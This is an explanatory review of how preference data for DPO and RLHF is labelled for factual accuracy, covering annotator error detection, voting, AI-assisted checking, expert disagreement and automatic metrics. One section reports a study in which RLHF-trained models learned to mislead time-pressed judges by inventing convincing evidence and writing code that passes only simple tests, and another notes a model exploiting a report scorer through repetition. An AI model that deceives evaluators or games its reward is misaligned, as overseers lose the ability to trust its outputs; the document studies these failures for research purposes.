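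Another decision is whether to allow ties. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians compare two models' answers to their own medical questions and choose either answer, a tie or neither. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had users compare two versions of the same model, one with web search and one without, and 45 per cent of 544 votes were ties. Without that option, many of those users would presumably have chosen on some small difference in style. The "neither" option matters too, because if both summaries wrongly gave the dose as 50 mg, a forced choice would still make one of them the chosen output. Developers normally have to drop pairs with no chosen answer before running DPO.

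When several annotators disagree, the developer can average their ratings, take a majority vote, drop the pair or ask an expert to decide. Hosking and colleagues averaged the overall ratings and took the majority answer on each error.

### What overall ratings reflect

Hosking and colleagues studied which errors lower an overall rating. They collected 900 texts, a mix of news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. Workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance, factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt (unfaithfulness). The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the errors and sets the weights of the least useful predictors to zero. Each weight estimates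 how far the rating falls when that error is present.

Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the rating, and the other four were very rare. Refusals lowered it the most, far more than factual errors or inconsistency did.

The raters may have cared more about facts than this result suggests. The error marks came from other crowdworkers, who missed most factual errors. If they passed many wrong outputs as correct, the regression would underestimate the effect of factual errors. The raters may also have failed to notice mistakes that they would have cared about.

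Asking about accuracy alone didn't fully separate it from general quality either. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated it below the other output more than 97 per cent of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in these outputs, although a text about the wrong subject is no less likely to be true. The researchers suspect that annotators let a first impression influence their answers about each error.

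Workers who checked for errors before giving an overall rating gave ratings that reflected the errors more closely. A developer who wants preference labels to reflect whether drug doses are correct could therefore have annotators check the doses first.

### Confident tone and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. In other cases they instructed the models to use technical language or short, simple words. Workers judged 1,500 outputs, and a separate group confirmed that the tone had changed as intended.

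Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the three researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs with each type of error. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent under the cautious instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: workers | Inconsistency: researchers |
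|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

By the researchers' count, cautious outputs had the fewest factual errors, followed by ordinary outputs (those written without any instruction) and then assertive ones. The workers ranked the three groups in the opposite order. Even if every error they marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary outputs, 57 per cent in cautious ones and 9 per cent in assertive ones.

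These detection rates are rough. With 300 outputs spread over five styles, the researchers judged about 60 of each, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent is only two or three outputs. They also concede that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. Taking the majority of several workers' marks leaves out any error that only one of them noticed, so the rates understate how well individual workers did. The cautious outputs were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, these problems don't easily explain the main result, which is that workers reported fewer errors in assertive text even though it contained, if anything, more of them.

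Readers may prefer answers with more citations even when the citations are irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. In 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

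These are correlations, so irrelevant citations may be more common in answers that people liked for other reasons. But users who regularly opened the links would probably have penalised irrelevant ones. The preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions, which suggests that users adjust their standards to the task.

### When extra votes make the label worse

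The effect of missed errors on preference labels is easy to work out in an invented example. An annotator compares the two summaries of the discharge note, and with probability q spots the wrong dose and chooses the short summary. An annotator who misses it chooses by style, and picks the accurate but plainer text with probability 0.3. The accurate text therefore wins with probability

p = q + 0.3 · (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.7q.

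If q is 0.4, the accurate text wins 58 per cent of the time, and if q is 0.2, it wins 44 per cent. A developer might hope to fix this by asking more annotators and taking the majority, but that only helps in the first case:

| Annotators voting | Accurate text wins, q = 0.4 | Accurate text wins, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 44% |
| 5 | 65% | 39% |
| 25 | 79% | 27% |

Majority voting makes the more likely choice more certain to win, whether it is right or wrong. It favors the accurate text only if p, the chance that an annotator picks that text, is above one half, which here requires a detection rate q above 2/7, or about 0.29. The rough detection rates from the tone experiment are 0.57 for cautious text, 0.21 for ordinary text and 0.09 for assertive text, so only the rate for cautious text is above the threshold. The exact threshold means little because the figure for annotators' preference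 for the fluent summary is invented, but an assertive wrong summary could easily win a majority.

An average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose half the pairs contain an obvious error, with q at 0.7, and half contain a subtle one, with q at 0.1. The average is still 0.4, and a single vote is still right 58 per cent of the time. But with very many votes, the majority would be right on nearly all the obvious errors and wrong on nearly all the subtle ones, so overall accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent.

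Raising q is usually better than adding votes. If the annotator had the discharge note and were told to compare the doses, q might be 0.9, and a single vote would be right 93 per cent of the time.

### Training on human approval

If annotators reward a confident tone, training on their choices may make models more confident without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive workers thought an output was and how highly they rated it. They also found that Llama 2 13B's outputs were more assertive than Command 52B's when rated quality was similar. Meta had trained Llama 2 with online reinforcement learning on human preferences, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores.

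The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the models also differ in size, training data and developer. Still, Command's results suggest that a model can earn good ratings without sounding so assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly tested the effect of training. They used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the older alternative to DPO in which a separate scoring function rewards the model's outputs. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program.

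People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Annotators without time limits had already established the correct answers and written fuller tests for the programs.

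| Task and scoring function | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

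The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests the students tried.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined its code and found that in the reading task, the scoring functions had no access to the passage. The model received only a short opening section, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the scoring functions could reward answers only for sounding plausible.

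Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chat preferences. They gave both the model and the scoring function the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain the other two versions, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

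This makes the original results poor evidence about what ordinary preference training does, though they do show that people short of time can accept many more wrong answers when the arguments for them become more persuasive. The corrected experiment also supports giving annotators access to sources, because training on general chat preferences raised accuracy considerably when the passage was available to check the answer against.

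### Help for annotators

A developer can raise the detection rate by giving annotators help from an AI system, but the annotators may copy its answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. A fact-checking model that searched the web judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual online workers and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several workers. Voting helped because most workers were right more often than wrong.

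The workers were still useful where the fact-checking model was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the model was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the workers' majority answer was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then gave workers nine different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Only showing them the search results and relevant quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved on working alone, raising individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the model was right (up to 86 per cent), but less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Combining the model's confident answers with a majority vote of workers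 who saw only the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent.

In a later round with the same pool of workers, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7 per cent, probably through practice. Showing everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, now made workers less accurate.

It is also unclear how widely this approach works. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model alone scored 68.9 per cent, and adding human answers where its confidence was low raised this only to 69.3. People were right and the model wrong in just 8.9 per cent of cases, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, showing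 people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, but the model alone scored 37.7 on the same questions. People improved mostly by adopting the model's correct suggestions, and did not get significantly better at catching its mistakes.

Results from law are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns reviewers who check whether a case meets the requirements for judgment when the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the errors they missed.

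For the discharge note, the DeepMind results support showing the annotator the line with the metoprolol dose next to each summary, without saying which summary is right.

### What specialists change

Doctors should be better than crowdworkers at spotting a suspicious dose, but they also respond to presentation. Wu and colleagues collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, 62 per cent of whom had at least five years of licensed experience. The clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy.

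Clinicians may have mentioned detail when both answers seemed accurate, so this doesn't mean they put detail before truth. Extra detail can also be medically useful. Some comments showed knowledge that few lay annotators would have. In one, a clinician recognised a structure typical of Alzheimer's disease in a tissue image and pointed out that the other model had described a different structure that wasn't there.

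The answers clinicians preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But after Wu and colleagues accounted for the overall strength of each model and other features, lists and bold text had a significant effect on which answers clinicians preferred, while length did not. Controlling for style hardly changed the ranking of the models, so style was probably not the main reason some models won, though it could still decide many close comparisons.

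Specialists also disagree with one another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 67 per cent on one set of diagnostic cases to 92 per cent on another. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a model's answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people answering randomly at that rate would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but the difference is smaller than their 77.5 per cent agreement rate might suggest.

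Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variance in the marks. The criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would therefore barely reduce the variation.

Better information might reduce disagreement among physicians a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a prompt lacked context or used ambiguous wording. The odds didn't rise when the uncertainty came from medicine itself, perhaps because physicians agreed that the answer should express that uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so complete records wouldn't eliminate most of it.

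Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. This was partly because the researchers used the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement, but a weaker effect remained when they corrected for that. Expert labels are therefore likely to be least reliable for preference pairs with two similar outputs, where they are probably needed most.

Specialists are expensive, so a developer may rely on very few of them, and a model can pick up their personal habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who explained their answers to questions about the meaning of sentences. A classifier identified the annotator 57 per cent of the time from one explanation and 96 per cent of the time from the average of 50. The researchers then ran DPO with one annotator's answers as chosen outputs and the others' equally valid answers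 as rejected ones. This made the model better at imitating that annotator than SFT alone did. If one doctor wrote or edited all the chosen summaries, the model could learn that doctor's habits in the same way.

### Sending specialists only the uncertain cases

One way to save expert time is to ask specialists only about cases on which language models disagree. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train small models that evaluate psychiatric interviews, notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. Five large language models each scored a piece of work from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. If enough of them agreed, their evaluations became examples for SFT. If not, a clinician read the work and chose the evaluation that matched it best. Evaluations with the same score as the clinician's choice became chosen outputs, and the rest became rejected outputs.

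Yang and colleagues tested the resulting evaluators on 40 new cases, using only scores on which three experts agreed unanimously. SFT raised the share of exact matches with the experts from 36 to 64 per cent, and DPO on the clinicians' choices raised it to 79 per cent. The experts' choices seem to have helped, but the researchers didn't compare them with an equal number of expert labels on randomly chosen cases, so the study doesn't show that sending experts only the uncertain cases is more efficient. Limiting the test to unanimous scores also leaves out the hard cases that the method is designed to send to experts.

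The method's main weakness is that clinicians never see cases where the five models agree on the wrong score. If all five accepted a fluent summary with an incorrect dose of 50 mg, no clinician would review the pair. A developer could guard against this by also sending clinicians a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

The study also compares lay people with experts, and the lay people did fairly well. Individual crowdworkers gave the same score as the experts 62.5 per cent of the time and were off by an average of 0.375 points. But these results seem to cover only empathy, because the trained evaluator's figures reported alongside them are identical to the empathy evaluator's. Most people can probably recognise a kind reply, but they may be much worse at judging a treatment plan.

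### What people notice beyond the facts

A program that compared every claim with the discharge note could find the wrong dose more reliably than a hurried annotator. But if it checked only the claims in the summaries, it wouldn't detect that the short summary leaves out the appointment with the family doctor and the repeat chest X-ray. A doctor would know that such an X-ray can reveal a tumour that the pneumonia had hidden, and could decide whether the omission matters enough to reject the summary.

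Doctors can also tell a harmful mistake, such as a doubled metoprolol dose, from a trivial one, a difference that claim precision doesn't measure. The doctor and medical students who checked the artificial errors in SYNFAC-EDIT made this kind of distinction.

Some important judgements have no reference text. HealthBench's criteria include whether an answer asks for missing information and whether it sends someone to emergency care when necessary. Physicians disagreed on 30 per cent of cases for the first criterion and 26 per cent for the second, so their labels are noisy, but they agreed on most cases.

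People are also consistent about some simpler problems. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. It therefore makes sense to ask about different problems separately. A developer could first have the doses checked against the note, then ask a doctor which of the remaining summaries includes everything the family doctor needs.

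## Labels from fact-checkers, reference texts and metrics

A developer can also label pairs without human judges. A program scores each output for accuracy, and the higher-scoring output in each pair becomes the chosen one. Automatic scoring costs far less than doctors' time and applies the same criterion to every pair. But DPO rewards whatever raises the score, which may include omitting or repeating information.

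### Scoring claims by search or by confidence

Tian and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 because human fact-checking was expensive. They cite a study by Min and colleagues in which professional checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

The researchers started with 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions. Llama-1-7B, a small open model, wrote ten short biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions per condition. The researchers then scored these texts in two ways.

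One method was FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answered that question 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers, and the text's score was the average over its claims. This method relies on a model being right more often when it keeps giving the same answer. The questions have to be precise. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might produce both "cello" and "basketball", which would lower the claim's score even if the model consistently answers "cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

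The confidence score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its answers match the claim. If a biography gave the wrong year of birth and the model gave the right year in 18 of 20 tries, the wrong claim would still score 0.9. The method also couldn't check the metoprolol dose in the discharge note unless the note was in the prompt, because general knowledge doesn't include one patient's dose.

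For each prompt, the researchers made a preference pair from every two texts whose scores differed, so ten biographies gave up to 45 pairs. They ran SFT on all the sampled texts and then DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2-7B, on people and conditions not in the training data.

| Model | Biographies: right | Wrong | Precision | Medical: right | Wrong | Precision |
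|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then DPO with Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| SFT, then DPO with confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-chat, then DPO with Wikipedia labels | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1% | 9.4 | 5.3 | 68.2% |
| Llama-2-chat, then DPO with confidence labels | 20.9 | 4.8 | 81.2% | 10.3 | 5.7 | 64.5% |

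Tian and colleagues' headline result compares the DPO model trained on Wikipedia labels with Llama-2-chat, Meta's general chat model. The DPO model's error rate was 58 per cent lower for biographies (10.5 instead of 25.2 per cent) and 40 per cent lower for medical questions (21.7 instead of 36.4 per cent). Llama-2-chat had no special training for either task, so the SFT model is a fairer comparison, but the reductions relative to it are at least as large. The DPO model also made more correct claims than the SFT model, so it didn't become more precise by saying less. With confidence labels, the number of correct claims fell slightly, and more of the gain came from leaving out wrong ones.

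The gains were smaller when the researchers started from the chat model, which is closer to what most developers do. In that setup, training on the Wikipedia labels cut the error rate by about a third for biographies and about an eighth for medical questions, but the average number of wrong claims per medical answer barely changed.

People hired online confirmed the main result for Llama-1. They checked its output against the relevant Wikipedia article and found that the precision of its biographies was 58.2 per cent after SFT and 84.6 per cent after DPO. For medical answers, precision was 66.2 per cent after SFT and 83.8 per cent after DPO. Errors peculiar to the automatic scorer therefore don't explain the gains, although the people and the scorer both relied on Wikipedia. The style also changed. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's text as less conversational than the SFT model's for 31 of 40 prompts,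 and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

Later researchers mostly kept this method. Yuan and colleagues used it for their biography pairs, while others turned to fields where they could check outputs against texts experts had already written.

### Scoring against a radiologist's report

Hospitals keep a radiologist's report with each chest X-ray, which gives developers a large supply of expert texts. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, used these reports to label pairs for CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a report from an X-ray. They worked in four steps:

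1. CheXagent wrote four reports for each of 80,000 cases.
2. A scorer compared each one with the radiologist's report on the same case.
3. The highest-scoring report became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. If all four had the same score, the researchers dropped the case.
4. They trained CheXagent on the pairs with DPO or a related method.

The scorer only has to compare two texts, because the radiologist has already interpreted the image. The researchers tried two scorers, GREEN and BERTScore. GREEN is a judge model made for radiology reports. BERTScore is a general-purpose measure of how similar two texts are, calculated from numerical representations of their words.

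The evaluation used CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels from a report, such as pneumonia, a fracture or an enlarged heart. The CheXbert score measures how closely the labels from the model's report match those from the radiologist's. The table includes a newer model, CheXagent-2, and KTO, a method that learns from single outputs marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

| Model and method | CheXbert score before | After, GREEN labels | After, BERTScore labels |
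|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, DPO | 47.9 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent, KTO | 47.9 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | 55.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

CheXagent's best relative gains were about 8 per cent with GREEN and 14 per cent with BERTScore. Surprisingly, BERTScore worked better despite being a generic measure. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model learned to exploit weaknesses in GREEN. Radiologists also use standard phrases, so a report that resembles the radiologist's wording usually contains the same findings.

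BERTScore's advantage may not generalize. It disappeared with CheXagent-2, and a radiologist who looked at three cases found the reports produced after training on GREEN labels better. CheXbert is only partly independent, because it too treats the radiologist's report as correct. A similarity score would be a poor choice for the discharge note, since two summaries can be almost identical even when one says "25 mg" and the other says "50 mg".

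The weakness in GREEN was that the training settings with the highest score also produced overlong reports. DPO increased the average length from 56 to 140 words, compared with 58 in the radiologists' own reports. Most of the added text was repetition, perhaps because GREEN counted repeated findings as further matches. The chosen and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9 per cent, so a small difference in length within pairs can lead to a large change in the length of the model's reports.

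To correct for length, Hein and colleagues divided the GREEN score of any report longer than the radiologist's by the ratio of the two lengths, so a report twice as long got half the score. Choosing settings by this corrected score brought the average report length down to 69 words. They used the corrected score only for this step, because relabelling the pairs and retraining would have taken too much computing power, so the length difference in the training data remained.

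A larger difference within pairs doesn't always make reports grow more. The difference was 19.3 per cent for CheXagent-2, but its reports only grew from 47 to 61 words, close to the radiologists' average.

### When the reference text leaves things out

A doctor's text is a poor standard for findings the doctor saw no reason to mention. If an intensive care team orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the radiologist may not mention a mildly enlarged heart. If a model correctly mentions it, that output gets a lower score, and DPO trains the model to leave the finding out. A legal database with missing cases would cause the same problem.

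Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-examine X-rays from a public dataset. The original reports didn't mention 11 per cent of the cases of fluid around the lungs that the radiologists identified, 38 per cent of the partly collapsed lungs and 44 per cent of the enlarged hearts. Omissions are clearly common, though these rates may be somewhat high because a finding counted if either radiologist thought it probable. The figure for enlarged hearts is also based on only 32 images.

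Kobayashi and colleagues built pairs that differ in a single finding. The model wrote a report. A larger model corrected it against the original, then made two versions, one that mentions the finding and one that omits it. The researchers discarded pairs if the editing had changed the length too much.

It remains to decide which version should be the chosen output. If the original report mentions the finding, the answer is clear. If it doesn't, the finding may be absent or the radiologist may have left it out. The researchers therefore changed the loss. Let A be the average DPO loss with the mention as the chosen output, over images that show the finding. Let N be the average loss with the omission as the chosen output, over images that don't show it. If α is the share of images that show the finding, the ideal loss is

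L = α · A + (1 − α) · N.

Nobody can compute N directly, because nobody knows which images lack the finding. But the average loss with the omission as the chosen output can be computed over all images. Call it B, and call the same average over images that do show the finding C. Then

B = α · C + (1 − α) · N,

so (1 − α) · N equals B − α · C, and the ideal loss becomes

L = α · A + B − α · C.

The images whose reports mention the finding serve as a sample for A and C. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 X-rays show an enlarged heart, but only 120 of their reports mention it. Ordinary DPO would train the model to omit the finding for the other 880 X-rays, including the 80 that show it. The corrected loss first pushes towards omission for all 1,000. It then uses the 120 known cases to estimate how much of that push came from the 200 enlarged hearts, and cancels that part.

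This requires a good estimate of α, and the mentioned cases must be a random sample of all cases. Kobayashi and colleagues first met both conditions artificially by deleting findings at random from reports with known labels. After they deleted 30 per cent of the findings, their model still reported 76 to 77 per cent of those that were present, while the percentage reported with ordinary DPO fell steadily as they deleted more.

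The corrected loss recovered more omitted findings overall on 500 real X-rays that five radiologists had labelled by majority vote, though the researchers consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. It didn't help with enlarged hearts, the finding radiologists omitted most often. A statistical test showed that mentioned and omitted cases looked systematically different, perhaps because radiologists mostly leave out mild ones.

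The same could happen with the discharge note. If a hospital doctor's summary left out the repeat chest X-ray, a scorer that used that summary as the reference would give the long summary a lower score for including the X-ray appointment.

### Combining imperfect metrics

When a model summarises a document, a scorer can compare the summary with the document, so it doesn't need an expert's text. Many metrics do this, but each misses some errors and penalises some accurate summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) therefore keeps a pair only if two metrics score the same summary higher. One measures how similar the summary and the document are in meaning, and the other estimates whether the document logically implies the summary.

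Suppose that two metrics each pick the right summary 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of pairs. Keeping only those pairs raises the share of correct labels from 80 per cent to 0.64 / 0.68 = 94 per cent. The real filter kept between 63 and 73 per cent of the pairs, which is consistent with this example. However, two less accurate metrics that often make the same mistakes could agree just as often, with a much lower share of correct labels.

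Ye and colleagues also made the two summaries in a pair very similar. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable texts as it generates, and paired the most probable summary with the second most probable, or with one written by always picking the most probable next token. They trained four models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. They measured consistency with the document using AlignScore, a metric they had not used for labelling.

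| Model | News: before | News: after | Reddit: before | Reddit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

The older models improved most, while the newer ones had less room to improve. On the Reddit posts, the researchers also compared three of the models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on people's overall preferences. That training lowered AlignScore by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama. This supports the view that overall preferences are a poor guide to accuracy.

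Keeping only the pairs on which the metrics agreed raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons. It lowered the score slightly in the other five, all with the two older models. For BART on the news articles, how similar the two summaries in a pair were mattered more. Training on pairs of similar summaries brought its AlignScore to 86.6 points, whereas pairing the best summary with a random sample brought it only to 72.0. The random samples were far less accurate, so those pairs differed more in factuality, but they also differed in many other ways.

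The summaries became slightly less appealing after DPO. GPT-4o-mini compared them for overall quality and preferred the earlier versions in seven of the eight cases. Its explanations cited the greater detail in the earlier summaries; the new ones were more abstract. Part of the gain in consistency may therefore come from leaving out details that could be wrong.

### Guarding against short and irrelevant answers

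In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this problem, first by filtering the pairs and then by changing the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering open-ended factual questions. For each of 4,000 questions, the model wrote ten answers, and VeriScore checked the claims in each against a web search. The researchers kept the pair with the largest difference in claim precision, provided that the difference was more than 10 percentage points and the chosen answer was at most 10 per cent longer or shorter than the rejected one. About 3,700 questions had a suitable pair.

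Because claim precision ignores omissions, the length condition was needed to keep DPO from teaching the model to write short answers.

The table compares DPO on these pairs with online reinforcement learning, both starting from the same SFT model. Results are averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answer over the original model's.

| Training | Claim precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
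|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO made the model almost as precise as online learning did, and its answers contained more correct claims than the original model's. The length condition therefore seems to have worked. But GPT-4o usually preferred the original answers, which suggests that DPO made answers less helpful in some other way.

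One way to be accurate without being helpful is to change the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage such answers, they used this reward in online learning:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

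The "+ 1" in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An answer with a single, correct claim scores 1/2, while one with 50 correct claims scores 50/51. The short summary of the discharge note has four claims, all correct, and scores 4/5, or 0.80. The long summary has nine correct claims out of ten and scores 9/11, or 0.82, so it ranks higher despite giving the wrong dose. A higher λ would widen the gap.

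Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately:

| Reward | λ | μ | Claim precision | Correct claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

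The model rewarded for precision and detail, but not relevance, had the highest precision of all. Its extra claims were often general facts with little bearing on the question, but a developer who looked only at precision and detail would still choose it. The model in the main comparison was rewarded for precision and relevance, but not separately for detail.

About two-thirds of the difference between DPO and online learning seems to come from the reward rather than from learning online. The DPO pairs took no account of relevance, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 37.8 per cent of the time. With online learning, it preferred them 43.5 per cent of the time when the reward also ignored relevance, and 54.4 per cent when the reward included it. A developer could probably recover some of the difference by also requiring the chosen output in each DPO pair to be relevant.

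The researchers used versions of VeriScore in both training and testing, with no human check. They ran the two versions with different language models, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned the quirks of one checker.

### When a judge model may replace annotators

Some qualities, such as relevance, are hard to measure by checking claims, so developers often use a judge model that compares whole outputs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether such a model is good enough to replace human annotators. At least three annotators and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators.

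In an invented example, three doctors and a judge model each choose between two summaries for each of 100 discharge notes. Compared with the first doctor, the model agrees better with the other two doctors on 12 notes, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. So the model does at least as well as the first doctor on 85 notes, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 88. Because a model is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance ε from the doctor's figure, then checks whether the model's figure is significantly higher. With ε at 0.2, the doctor's figure falls to 68, and the model's is significantly higher. With ε at 0.1, the doctor's figure falls only to 78, and the difference isn't significant (p = 0.09).

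The researchers repeat this for each annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of the ten datasets in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

The requirement that the same people label every item is awkward for preference data, where many people often label a few pairs each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how well the three agree. The model passes if this raises disagreement by no more than about 10 per cent. With a standard prompt, 35 per cent of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, 47 per cent passed, though picking the best of several attempts makes a pass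 more likely by chance.

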